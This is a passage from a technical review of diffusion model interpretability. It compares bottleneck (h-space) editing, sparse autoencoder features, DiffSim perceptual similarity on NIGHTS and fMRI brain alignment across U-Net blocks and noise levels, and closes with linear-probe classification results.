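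Their reasons were partly structural. The bottleneck has the lowest resolution, and no skip connection feeds directly into it. It is also compact in the network they diagram, where its 8 × 8 grid with 512 channels holds 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in a 256 × 256 colour image.

They also tried their editing method on the other layers. Changing any of the first six had hardly any visible effect. Edits to the layers just before and after the bottleneck gave the desired results but were difficult to tune, and edits to later layers produced severe artefacts. The evidence consists of example images, so it shows where this method works best but doesn't measure how much meaning each layer contains. A layer near the output could represent objects well and still be hard to edit, because few layers remain to smooth out an unnatural change.

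### How an h-space edit works

Kwon and colleagues start from a deterministic generation rule called DDIM, in which each step has two parts:

```
x_(t-1) = sqrt(a_(t-1)) * P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t - sqrt(1 - a_t) * e_theta) / sqrt(a_t)
D_t = sqrt(1 - a_(t-1)) * e_theta
```

P_t is the current estimate of the clean image. D_t adds back some of the estimated noise, so the result has the right noise level for the next step.

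Both parts depend on the noise estimate e_theta, which causes a problem for editing. If an edit changes e_theta by an amount s, the next image changes by

```
[sqrt(1 - a_(t-1)) - sqrt(a_(t-1) * (1 - a_t) / a_t)] * s
```

With a_t = 0.25 and a_(t-1) = 0.2525, this is (0.865 − 0.870) s, or about −0.006 s. The two changes almost cancel out. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the edit only to P_t:

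```
x_(t-1) = sqrt(a_(t-1)) * P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)
```

Here h_t is the bottleneck activation and Δh_t is the shift added to it. The U-Net makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the shift and one without. In the example, the edit changes the next image by −0.870 s, about 150 times as much as before.

The asymmetry may not be essential, though. The changes nearly cancel within a single step, but the small remainders can add up over hundreds of steps if they point the same way. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that bottleneck edits also work when both parts change.

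To make a photographed face smile, the full procedure is:

1. Run DDIM backwards from the photograph to find a noisy image that regenerates it.
2. Train a small network to produce Δh_t from h_t and t. Its loss uses CLIP to push the image in the direction that leads from "face" to "smiling face", and penalises other changes to the picture.
3. Generate the image again, adding Δh_t during the early steps only.
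4. Finish without the shift, adding some fresh noise in the last steps to improve quality.

The diffusion model stays frozen. The edit for a smile runs from 100% noise down to about 51%. Bigger changes need more steps, so when turning a photo into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait, the edit continues down to about 32% noise.

### What the edits showed

Kwon and colleagues edited faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, using a separate model for each. A shift optimised to make one face smile also worked on other faces, whereas a shift in the noise estimate distorted them. Doubling a shift strengthened its effect, and reversing the smile shift made people smile less, although training had not included negative shifts. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined all three changes.

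The shifts were also similar from step to step. A single vector, averaged over images and steps, worked almost as well for attributes common in the training data but was less exact for unfamiliar ones, such as Pixar style.

In a survey, 80 participants compared these edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits 94.9% of the time for familiar facial attributes and 63.1% for unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the method works, but the participants didn't compare edits at the bottleneck with edits in other blocks.

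The method also has a limited range. It mostly changes the main object and seldom affects the overall style or objects at the edges.

### Finding directions without a description

Kwon and colleagues had to say what they wanted to change. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, instead searched for the directions to which the bottleneck is most sensitive. They used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a tiny change in the noisy image changes the bottleneck:

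```
J = dh / dx
J v_i = λ_i u_i
```

The vector v_1 is the direction in the noisy image that changes the bottleneck most, v_2 is the most effective direction at right angles to v_1, and so on. Each u_i is the matching direction in the bottleneck. Park and colleagues edited the noisy image along one v_i at a single step and looked at the result to see what the direction meant. They used the bottleneck to find the directions but did not edit the bottleneck directly.

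They applied this to pixel models trained on faces, animals, flowers, churches, bedrooms or ImageNet, and to Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the pixel models, edits at 100% noise changed coarse properties such as age or species, while edits at 60% changed finer ones such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. Random directions of the same kind only degraded the image.

Park and colleagues could transfer a direction from one image to another at 100% noise, but this worked poorly at 60%, where the sensitive directions differed more between images. This limits Kwon and colleagues' finding that one shift works for all images. Kwon and colleagues had trained their shifts to produce a chosen attribute, whereas Park and colleagues used the directions the network was most sensitive to.

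Haas and colleagues worked mainly with a model of celebrity faces. They used PCA to find directions that apply to many images, the Jacobian to find directions specific to one image, and an attribute classifier to find directions for properties chosen in advance. The results were weaker for churches and bedrooms. Directions could also mix attributes. In Park and colleagues' experiments, adding a beard turned a woman into a man, probably because the training data contained few women with beards.

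*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Kwon and colleagues' h-space procedure, and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) extends it to artistic style in a latent diffusion model. In the second study, bottleneck activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four timesteps shown. The bottleneck can therefore represent style, even though the original edits rarely changed it.

### Comparing blocks with sparse autoencoders

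Newer studies of text-to-image models often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

```
activation ≈ s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + ... + s_n f_n
```

Most of the coefficients s are zero for any input. As *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, so its reconstruction loss determines what the dictionary represents. Training uses no human judgments, although people can often name a feature after looking at the images that activate it.

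Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (*One-Step is Enough*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose the four of its 11 cross-attention blocks that seemed to affect the image most. For each block, they learned a dictionary of 5,120 features that describe how the block changes the activations. They could then add or remove a feature in a chosen part of the image.

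To compare the blocks, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. They ranked the features by how much their share of the activation differed between the two images, then transferred the top ones from one image to the other. The table shows which blocks these features came from and the role the researchers tentatively suggest for each block.

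| Block in SDXL Turbo | Edits that drew on it most | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | None | Overall composition |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | None | Abstract information, role unclear |
| up.0.0 | Objects, content and pose | Adding detail |
| up.0.1 | Colour, material, background and style | Colour, texture and style |

The decoder blocks contribute most in this ranking, and the bottleneck contributes little. But the ranking measures how much activations differ, not how much editing each block alone changes the picture. Surkov and colleagues selected few features from down.2.1 in this test, yet editing them by hand had strong effects. The paired images probably had similar layouts already, which would leave a composition block with little to change. Manual edits to mid.0, the bottleneck, were also less effective, so the evidence that it has a weak effect is stronger. Even so, mid.0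 was among the four most influential of the 11 blocks.

These block names don't refer to equivalent blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1. In SDXL Turbo, up.0 has cross-attention, unlike Up 0 in the smaller models. All four blocks in the table work on a 16 × 16 grid, so this bottleneck doesn't have a lower resolution than its neighbours.

Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using averaged activations from pet photographs at 2.5% noise. Bottleneck features grouped animals by their position against the background, Up 1 features grouped them by breed, and Up 2 features responded to textures such as grass. Based on the images that activated each feature most, GPT-4o rated 47% of Up 1 features as fine-grained, compared with 25% of bottleneck features.

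With photographs from broader categories, however, the bottleneck's features matched the categories better, while some Up 1 features grouped sketches or objects on white backgrounds. The bottleneck therefore seems to represent coarse categories and layout, which fits its use in editing. But these results only show which images activate a feature, not what changing it does.

### When each property becomes fixed

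Surkov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary diffusion models form layout first, then content, and finally material and style over the denoising steps. In SDXL Turbo, they see a similar order across blocks within a single pass, from composition in the encoder to colour and texture in the decoder. A block's role might therefore depend on how many steps the model takes.

Some evidence weighs against a large effect of this kind. The dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step generation also reconstructed activations well during four-step generation and 20-step generation with the original SDXL model. The active features settled quickly and then changed little. The features seem stable, although their influence on the picture could still vary from step to step.

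Other studies train across denoising steps. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses activations from every denoising step of Stable Diffusion to find and remove concepts. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for several U-Net blocks and the whole denoising process. This should make the blocks easier to compare, because with separate dictionaries it is hard to tell whether two blocks have the same feature.

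Park and colleagues found that the prompt strongly affected the sensitive directions of Stable Diffusion 2.1's bottleneck at noise levels above about 70%, and affected them less at lower noise. With the prompt "lion", editing along any of the leading directions made an animal look more like a lion. The stronger effect at high noise agrees with the odd-one-out results, where text also helped most at those levels.

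### Why editing and similarity can disagree

The ability to edit an image puts almost no constraint on zero-shot alignment. Multiplying one bottleneck channel by 100 and dividing it by 100 just before the next block would leave the generated images unchanged, and every edit would still work if its direction were rescaled in the same way. But cosine similarities measured between those two steps could be completely different, because that one channel would dominate them.

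Affine probing is closer to editing in this respect, because its weight matrix can undo the rescaling if the penalty on large weights is weak enough.

The two tests also measure different things. Making a face smile requires a direction that separates two states of the same face, which may account for only a tiny part of the differences between images. In the odd-one-out test, whether a knife is closer to a table or to a candelabra depends on everything that differs between the three. A model could therefore have a perfect smile direction and still group objects in ways that people would find strange.

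The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has low odd-one-out accuracy, yet Park and colleagues used it to find meaningful edits. Some of these edits caused abrupt changes, especially at 100% noise, but random directions did much worse.

Editing can show cause and effect. If adding a feature reliably turns a pig into a bunny, later layers must respond to that feature. A block's similarities, by contrast, could match human judgment because of information that the rest of the network doesn't use. But a similarity test covers the relations among thousands of objects at once, including ones that nobody thought to edit, and it can reveal structure in blocks where edits fail for technical reasons.

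### Small models, large models and the missing comparison

It is tempting to conclude that the bottleneck is the most meaningful layer in small models but not in large ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish this:

| | h-space editing of faces | Odd-one-out test of Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Faces, without text | Billions of varied images with captions |
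| Input to the U-Net | Pixels | Latents |
| Size of the bottleneck | One sixth of the input | Five times the input |
| Noise level | 100% to about 51% for a smile | Best scores mostly at 5% to 30% |
| Activations used | All grid positions | Average over positions |
| Measure of success | The chosen attribute changes | Similarities match human choices |

The size of the bottleneck could matter a lot. Stable Diffusion doesn't have to compress what it sends through this layer, as a face model does, so there is less reason to expect an especially abstract representation in its bottleneck.

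There is also some evidence that varied training data makes directions less general. In a model trained on ImageNet, Kwon and colleagues found that a single orange, a pile of oranges, a cut orange and a segment all had different representations, so they had to collect similar images before training a shift. Park and colleagues found that the bottleneck's sensitive directions changed more between noise levels in an ImageNet model than in a face model.

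These findings give some support to Linhardt and colleagues' suggestion that varied training data makes concepts harder to extract with simple linear methods. But the well-aligned bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a counterexample, and the ImageNet edits worked once Kwon and colleagues narrowed down the images.

A fairer comparison would apply both tests to the same networks. Researchers could measure odd-one-out accuracy in every block of the ImageNet model, and try the same edits in every block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. If the bottleneck of 2.1 were as easy to edit as that of 1.5, despite its lower alignment, that would be strong evidence that alignment and ease of editing are separate properties.

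## Perceptual similarity tests and brain recordings

The human data so far cover which objects go together and what properties they have. People can also judge how alike two pictures of the same kind of object look, and brain scans record responses to pictures without requiring a judgment. Diffusion features agree with these data too, though not always at the same blocks and noise levels.

### Choosing the picture that looks closer

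The NIGHTS dataset contains 20,019 image triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations of it. People chose the variation that looked more similar to the reference. According to *LipSim* (2023), these choices were checked with a second test, in which people judged whether the reference and one of the variations were the same or different.

Recognising the object helps little in this task, because both candidates are variations of the same reference. The judgement depends on differences in pose, layout, shape and colour. Random guessing gives 50%, compared with 33.3% in the odd-one-out test, so raw scores from the two tests are not comparable.

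*DiffSim* (Song, Liu and Shou, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 2,120 triplets in the NIGHTS test set, without training the model on human judgments. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a closely related model, generated the images in the test set.

### How DiffSim matches two images

DiffSim adds noise to both images, runs them through the U-Net and compares them inside a self-attention layer. Normally, such a layer compares the query from each position with the keys of all positions in the same image, and returns a weighted average of their values. DiffSim does this twice with the queries from image A, first using A's own keys and values, then using those of image B:

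```
AAS(A, B) = cos( attn(Q_A, K_A, V_A), attn(Q_A, K_B, V_B) )

DiffSim(A, B) = ( AAS(A, B) + AAS(B, A) ) / 2
```

AAS stands for Aligned Attention Score. If a position in A shows a dog's ear, the second calculation gathers values from wherever B shows something similar. The score is high if the features gathered from B resemble those gathered from A. The second line makes the measure symmetric by repeating the comparison starting from B.

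A small example shows how this differs from the methods in earlier sections. Suppose each image has a grid of four positions, each showing either dog or grass, and the dog and grass vectors are at right angles. Image A has a dog in the first position and grass in the rest. The table compares A with two other images, assuming attention is sharp enough to pick out only matching positions.

| Image compared with A | Position by position | After averaging | Attention matching |
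|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the last position, grass elsewhere | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog in the first three positions, grass in the last | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Averaging gives the same result wherever the dog is, but the result changes with the dog's size. In this idealised case, neither position nor size affects attention matching. Real attention is less sharp, so DiffSim remains somewhat sensitive to both.

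Every position in the grid still counts, including the background. Song and colleagues show a failed search in which a picture of cats returned pictures of dogs against similar backgrounds, and they suggest cropping the image to the subject. Averaged vectors have a similar weakness.

### Results on NIGHTS

The table compares DiffSim with CLIP, DINO v2 (an image encoder trained without labels) and LPIPS (an older measure of visual difference that uses features from image classifiers).

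| Method | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| DiffSim, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.52% |
| DINO v2 with attention matching | 86.47% |
| DINO v2 | 85.24% |
| CLIP | 82.26% |
| CLIP with attention matching | 82.18% |
| DiffSim, SDXL | 78.05% |
| LPIPS | 71.13% |
| DiffSim, DiT-XL/2 at 512 pixels | 67.92% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 compares much better with other vision models here than in the odd-one-out test, where CLIP beat it. But it leads DINO v2 by only 1.28 points, or 27 of the 2,120 triplets. With attention matching, DINO v2 comes within one triplet of DiffSim.

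The comparison also favours DiffSim because Song and colleagues searched over layers and timesteps for each benchmark and reported the best result. Choosing a setting on the same triplets used for the final score makes that score somewhat too high. The choice of features also affects the other models' scores. In a separate comparison that used only their last layers, DINO v2 scored 81.00% and CLIP 75.84%, several points below their scores in the table. So the NIGHTS results show that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can compete with the best general-purpose encoders on visual likeness, but not that it is better.

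That separate comparison was an ablation, in which the team removed attention matching to see how much it mattered. Without matching, plain cosine similarity on the diffusion features scored 66.75%, where chance is 50%. With matching, the score was 86.82%, slightly different from the main result. Matching therefore added about 20 points for the diffusion features, compared with about five for DINO v2.

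The low score does not show that cosine similarity fails on diffusion features in general. Song and colleagues attribute it to features that do not line up between images, which suggests that they compared the grids position by position. Averaging each grid over its positions would also remove this problem and might raise the score well above 66.75%. They also kept the layer and timestep fixed for the ablation, and others might work better for plain cosine similarity.

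Some other diffusion models do worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL scores 8.5 points lower, although it is newer and larger. Two versions of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, score 63.38% and 67.92%. Song and colleagues suggest that the transformer loses spatial information when it cuts the image into patches, and that ImageNet is too small a training set. Neither reason explains SDXL's lower score, since it has a U-Net and a large training set.

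### Blocks and timesteps in DiffSim

On NIGHTS, timesteps around 500 to 600 out of 1,000 (a noise level of about 50% to 60%) work well. Song and colleagues found that blocks near the middle of the U-Net ("Down sample layer 2" and "Up sample layer 0") suit this task. For artistic style, they recommend blocks nearer the ends ("Down sample layer 0" and "Up sample layer 1") and a timestep of about 900.

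Song and colleagues' "Up 0" is probably not Stable Diffusion's Up 0 block, because DiffSim's default version needs a self-attention layer and that block does not have one. They do not explain their numbering, but if they count only decoder blocks with attention, their "Up 0" would be Stable Diffusion's Up 1, the block with the highest odd-one-out accuracy, and their "Up 1" would be its Up 2. This would also explain the pairing with Down 2, since Stable Diffusion's Down 2 and Up 1 both work on a 16 × 16 grid.

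If this reading is right, the same decoder block works best for both visual likeness and object concepts, but at different noise levels. Song and colleagues describe searching only the down-sampling and up-sampling blocks, so their result doesn't show that the bottleneck, which also has a self-attention layer, is worse than Up 1 on NIGHTS.

The evidence on style is based less directly on human judgments. It comes mainly from Sref, a benchmark of 508 styles with four Midjourney images each. Artists chose the styles, but nobody judged the individual triplets. The correct answer is the image generated with the same style setting as the reference. DiffSim gets 97.40% right, compared with 87.20% for DINO v2 and 84.60% for CLIP.

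The team also tried computing similarity from the cross-attention layers, after replacing the text with CLIP features of the other image. This version scored 79.16% on NIGHTS, below plain CLIP. A majority vote among CLIP, DINO v2 and the standard DiffSim reached 89.43%, higher than any of the three alone, so their errors must differ to some extent.

### Images that branch from a shared path

Lew and colleagues used noise levels differently, to study how much a picture changes when a model partly destroys and regenerates it. They added noise to a reference image up to a chosen step and let FLUX denoise it from there. The resulting variant shares the reference's path up to the branching point, or "fork". Forking at high noise preserves little more than coarse structure, while forking at low noise changes only details.

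In the first human study, 30 participants saw a reference image with five variants, each forked at a different step, and ranked the variants by similarity to the reference. They gave 1,982 responses for 190 ImageNet photographs. Variants forked at higher noise looked less like the reference, and the rank correlation between the participants' order and the order of the forks was 0.970, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

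Some correlation is almost inevitable, since adding more noise destroys more of the original. The second study was harder because it compared variants of different references. Each of 250 questions showed two pairs of images, such as a dog with its variant and a building with its variant, and participants chose which pair was more alike. The 28 participants gave 5,713 responses, 90.2% of which agreed with the order of the forks.

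Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two forks were, out of 50 denoising steps:

| Gap between the forks | Individual choices that agree | Majority answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 steps | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| 11–20 steps | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| 21–30 steps | 97.0% | 100% |
| 31–40 steps | 99.5% | 100% |
| 41–50 steps | 99.8% | 100% |

The overall agreement of 90.2% weights every row equally, because each row has 50 questions. If both forks were drawn at random from the 50 steps, small gaps would be more common and agreement would be about 84%, as estimated from the table.

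Lew and colleagues describe the smallest gaps as too close to call, but people found them easier than this suggests. Two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer 75.4% of the time in the first row. If a share p of people favour the more popular answer to each question, then

```
p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = 0.754,   so p ≈ 0.86
```

An ideal predictor could therefore match up to about 86% of individual choices, while the forks match 64.3%. The branching step often fails to predict which pair is closer even when people agree on the answer. One likely reason is that regenerating an image from the same noise level changes some pictures more than others.

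In these experiments, the noise level at which two generated images diverge is a good predictor of how different they look, which supports the idea that denoising moves from coarse structure to fine detail. Because the experiments test images rather than activations, they cannot show which FLUX block's features best match human judgment, or at which noise level.

### Mapping Stable Diffusion onto the brain

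Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. A scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and researchers can try to predict each voxel's response to a picture from a network's activations. This measure of alignment does not depend on the participant making a choice. Accurate predictions mean that the activations contain information about the brain's response, though the person may not use that information to judge similarity.

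Yang, Gee and Shi (2023), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, made such predictions for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six other types of vision model. They used data from the first three participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who looked at thousands of photographs while in a high-resolution scanner. They set aside a tenth of the 27,750 trials for testing.

Their method learns where in the network to look for the information that predicts each voxel. It has four parts:

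1. For each voxel, choose a position in the image and read the activations there. This helps because many visual areas respond to a particular part of the field of view.
2. Give each layer a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Choose how much to rely on the chosen position and how much on a summary of the whole image. For Stable Diffusion, the summary is the average over all positions.
4. Fit a linear formula to the resulting vector.

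In symbols, for voxel i and layer l,

```
v_i = sum over l of w_il * [ (1 - s_i) * local_il + s_i * global_l ]

predicted response = c_i · v_i + b_i
```

Here w_il is the weight of the layer, s_i is the reliance on the summary, and c_i and b_i are the linear weights and the offset. Because layers have different channels, the method first maps each layer's channels to a shared set. It also keeps the selected positions and layers similar across neighbouring voxels, which reduces the effect of noise in the scans.

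After fitting, the weights w_il form a map from brain to network. If nearly all the weight for a face-selective voxel is on one layer, that layer is the most useful for predicting the voxel's response, whereas the choice of layer hardly matters if the weights are spread evenly. Yang and colleagues measure how concentrated the weights are with a confidence score, which is 1 when a single layer has all the weight and 0 when all layers have equal weight.

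To study noise levels, they kept the layer fixed and instead selected one of 50 timesteps for each voxel. The fixed layer, the sixth in their numbering of the decoder, has 1,280 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, which makes it the last of the three layers in Up 1. The network received an empty prompt.

### Timesteps separate brain regions more than layers do

In an image classifier or CLIP, different regions of the visual brain are often matched to clearly different layers. In Stable Diffusion, Yang and colleagues found that the regions differed less by layer, in both the encoder and the decoder, and more by timestep. Regions that respond to bodies tended to match step 30, mid-level areas matched steps 35 to 40, and early visual areas matched the last steps.

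The steps seem to count from the noisy end, since step 0 scores worst in every region. Step 20 would then be a noise level of about 60%, and step 40 about 20%. For these steps, the table shows R² for one participant, where higher is better, and the shortfall from the best model at each voxel, where lower is better.

| Brain region | Responds to | R², step 20 | R², step 40 | Shortfall, step 20 | Shortfall, step 40 |
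|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Edges and their orientation | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| OPA | Space and navigation | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| EBA | Bodies | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| FFA | Faces | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| PPA | Scenes | 0.104 | 0.123 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

These R² values look low partly because single fMRI responses are noisy, and Yang and colleagues did not correct for this. Averaged over all voxels in one participant, Stable Diffusion reaches 0.125 at its best steps, close to DINO v2 (0.126) and CLIP (0.132) and above a classifier trained on ImageNet (0.120). Diffusion features are also competitive for predicting brain responses, then, but they have not become the standard choice. *StimFlow* (2026) describes recent models of this kind as using DINO v2 or CLIP features, and describes the question of which features best fit the visual cortex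 as open.

The claim that regions prefer different timesteps needs care because the scores are nearly flat from step 35 onwards. At steps 35, 40, 45 and 50, the scores are 0.170, 0.169, 0.170 and 0.169 for the body area EBA, and 0.212, 0.215, 0.215 and 0.213 for V1, with a stated uncertainty of 0.001. One step can score highest for a voxel even if another predicts its response almost equally well, so a map of preferred steps can exaggerate the differences.

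At high noise, the regions do differ substantially. The next table gives each score as a share of the score at step 40.

| Step | Approximate noise level | V1 | EBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 60% | 91% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 63% | 21% |

Noise worsens predictions far more for the extrastriate body area (EBA) than for V1. This would be expected if coarse visual structure survives at noise levels that remove object identity. The decline for EBA resembles the one in the odd-one-out results, where Up 1 of the same model kept 79% of its margin over chance at 60% noise and 44% at 80%. The two measures have different units, so the close match may be partly coincidental, but both suggest that information about objects is lost above 60% noise.

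V1 remains predictable even at 100% noise, which surprised Yang and colleagues. A likely explanation is that they obtained the noisy latents by running generation backwards from the photograph, so even the noisiest latent carries information about the picture. Scores at the noisy end would probably be lower with randomly drawn noise, which carries no such information.

Layers might separate less than timesteps because skip connections give several layers the same information, so those layers predict a voxel's response about equally well. Their activations could still differ in how good they are on their own.

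### Other brain studies give a mixed picture

Takagi and Nishimoto (2022), in *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, mainly wanted to reconstruct what people had seen, but they also related parts of the U-Net to brain regions. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, summarise the study as finding that the bottleneck matched the visual cortex best at the noisiest step. As denoising went on, the first layer better matched lower visual areas and the bottleneck higher ones.

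Takagi and Nishimoto's result seems to contradict that of Yang and colleagues, whose scores are worst at high noise. The text input could explain the difference, since Takagi and Nishimoto gave the network a description of the picture as well as the noised latent, while Yang and colleagues used an empty prompt. In the odd-one-out test of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the bottleneck also had its best score at 90% noise when the network received the object's name, but not when it received the photograph alone. At high noise, the bottleneck may predict brain activity from the description rather than from the image.

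*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) points out another gap in this kind of analysis, which relates layers and steps to the brain but doesn't show which parts of the generated image are affected over time.

Sun, Li and Moens (2023), in *Decoding Realistic Images from Brain Activity with Contrastive Self-supervision and Latent Diffusion*, analysed encoder and decoder features separately. They ran the regression in the opposite direction, from fMRI responses to U-Net activations, at steps 0, 50, 150 and 250 of a 250-step denoising process. As denoising progressed, more voxels contributed strongly to predicting the encoder's features, and fewer to predicting the decoder's. Part of visual area V3A contributed to predicting the decoder's features but not the encoder's.

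The team takes this as a sign that the encoder and decoder may capture different levels of visual information, but the results are a weak basis for ranking blocks. The team counted voxels with large regression weights, and a large weight does not show that the prediction is accurate. A voxel can also receive a large weight because it helps cancel noise in its neighbours. The U-Net was also generating pictures under guidance from the same kind of brain data that the regression then used as its input, so some of the link between brain and network was there by design.

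The newest work studies video models. Bang and colleagues compared activations from video diffusion transformers, at every combination of layer and denoising step, with brain scans of ten people watching three-second clips. They selected the best combination on training videos and measured its accuracy on separate ones, which avoids the problem with DiffSim's search.

In one experiment, Wan 2.1, a 40-layer model, received a noised version of the clip that people had watched, without any text. Its activations matched the visual cortex best at layer 8 and step 16 of 50, counting from the noisy end. That is a noise level of roughly 68% by step count, much higher than the best levels for photographs in Stable Diffusion, although the two models' noise schedules differ.

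In the other experiment, Helios, a model fine-tuned from Wan 2.1, received the clean clip and generated the next second of video. The activations for the future frames matched brain activity best at layer 11 and at the noisiest step. Accuracy was 0.334, compared with 0.301 for the noised clip, after correction for noise in the scans. The advantage was largest in higher visual areas and absent in the primary visual cortex.

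Bang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the visual cortex predicts what comes next, but the result may have a simpler explanation. At the noisiest step, the future frames contain no picture yet, so any information about the clip in their activations must have come from the clean frames through attention. To continue the clip, the model has to summarise what is happening in it, and that summary might match higher visual areas even if the brain makes no predictions. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the prediction task alone.

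In a follow-up experiment, the researchers strengthened one of eight layers at a time during generation, and five observers compared the resulting videos in 720 trials. Observers tended to prefer videos made by strengthening the layers that better matched the brain scans (correlation 0.75). This result is suggestive at best because it covers only eight layers, and preferring a video is different from judging similarity.

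### Why the preferred settings differ

The table puts the results next to each other, leaving out experiments in which the network received a text prompt or a clean video.

| Human data or task | Model | Best blocks or layers | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and Turbo | Up 1 | Mostly 5% to 30% |
| Visual likeness (NIGHTS) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Down 2 and probably Up 1 | 50% to 60% |
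| Style (Sref) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Down 0 and probably Up 2 | About 90% |
| fMRI, photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Little separation | About 0% to 30% |
| fMRI, videos | Wan 2.1 | Layer 8 of 40 | About 68% |

The preference for inner or outer blocks is easier to explain. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Stable Diffusion in which intermediate features reflected meanings shared across objects, while early layers captured fine detail. Style depends on colours, brushwork and texture, so it makes sense that blocks near the input and output represent it well. To judge a dog's pose, the network must first locate the dog's parts, which takes more processing.

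The noise levels are more surprising, because fine visual likeness needs a noisier image than broad concepts do. This may be because noise removes distracting details. For example, two pictures in the same style can show a castle and a cat, and at 90% noise little remains of either subject, while the overall colours survive. On NIGHTS, moderate noise hides small differences in texture that people may overlook but leaves pose and layout intact.

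Such filtering can help less on the odd-one-out test, because averaging over positions already discards much of the fine detail, and telling a candelabra from a lamp may depend on small parts that noise would hide. The same loss of object identity could explain why predictions for the body area get worse at high noise. The video result fits this explanation less well, although a clip shows the same objects in many frames, which could help the network recognise them through more noise.

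The scoring method could also explain part of the gap. Attention matching combines values from many similar positions, which averages out some of the random noise and may let DiffSim work at higher noise levels. DiffSim also uses activations inside an attention layer, while the odd-one-out test uses the output of a whole block. Separating the effect of the task from that of the method would require scoring THINGS with attention matching and NIGHTS with averaged vectors, using the same blocks and noise levels.

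## Which layers and noise levels work best for classification

Researchers have also looked for the blocks and noise levels that best predict category labels, and they have done so in many more diffusion models. They usually train a linear probe, which takes the averaged activations r from one block at one noise level and calculates a probability for each category:

```
p = softmax(W r + c)
```

W has one row of weights per category. Training adjusts W and c to make the correct labels more probable, while the diffusion model stays frozen. A grid search repeats this for many combinations of block and noise level and compares accuracy on new images. Images can also be classified by comparing denoising errors under different labels, but that method uses the network's output, so researchers can't use it to compare blocks.

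### The first grid search

Xiang, Yang and colleagues ran the first broad search of this kind in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023). They tested three models: DDPM, an early diffusion model with a small U-Net; EDM, which has a larger U-Net and a better training recipe; and DiT-XL/2, a transformer that works on latents. The U-Nets were trained on unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 (ten categories) or Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). DiT-XL/2 was trained on ImageNet with category labels, but the team switched off its label input for the test.

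| Model | Images | Best block | Best step | Noise s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 7 of 12 | 11 of 1,000 | 0.05 | 88.5% |
| EDM | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 6 of 15 | 4 of 18 | – | 95.9% |
| DiT-XL/2 | CIFAR-10, enlarged to 256 | 12 of 28 | 121 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 84.3% |
| DDPM | Tiny-ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 2 of 12 | 45 of 1,000 | 0.16 | 46.8% |
| EDM | Tiny-ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 7 of 20 | 14 of 50 | – | 50.0% |
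| DiT-XL/2 | Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged to 256 | 13 of 28 | 91 of 1,000 | 0.31 | 66.3% |

For the two U-Nets, the block numbers count from the start of the decoder. The column for s gives the strength of the noise relative to the image, which makes different schedules easier to compare:

```
s = sqrt((1 - a_t) / a_t)
```

In DDPM's schedule, a_t is the product of (1 − b_i) over the first t steps, where b_i rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 11 steps, a_t is 0.998 and s is 0.05. DiT-XL/2 uses the same schedule. EDM spaces its steps differently, so this calculation doesn't work for its step numbers.

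The best settings all use a small amount of noise. At step 11, it is barely visible. DiT-XL/2 works best with more, perhaps partly because the images are enlarged. Each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes a patch of 64 pixels, so the network can average out more of the noise. The comparison is rough, though, because DDPM adds noise to pixels and DiT-XL/2 adds it to latents.

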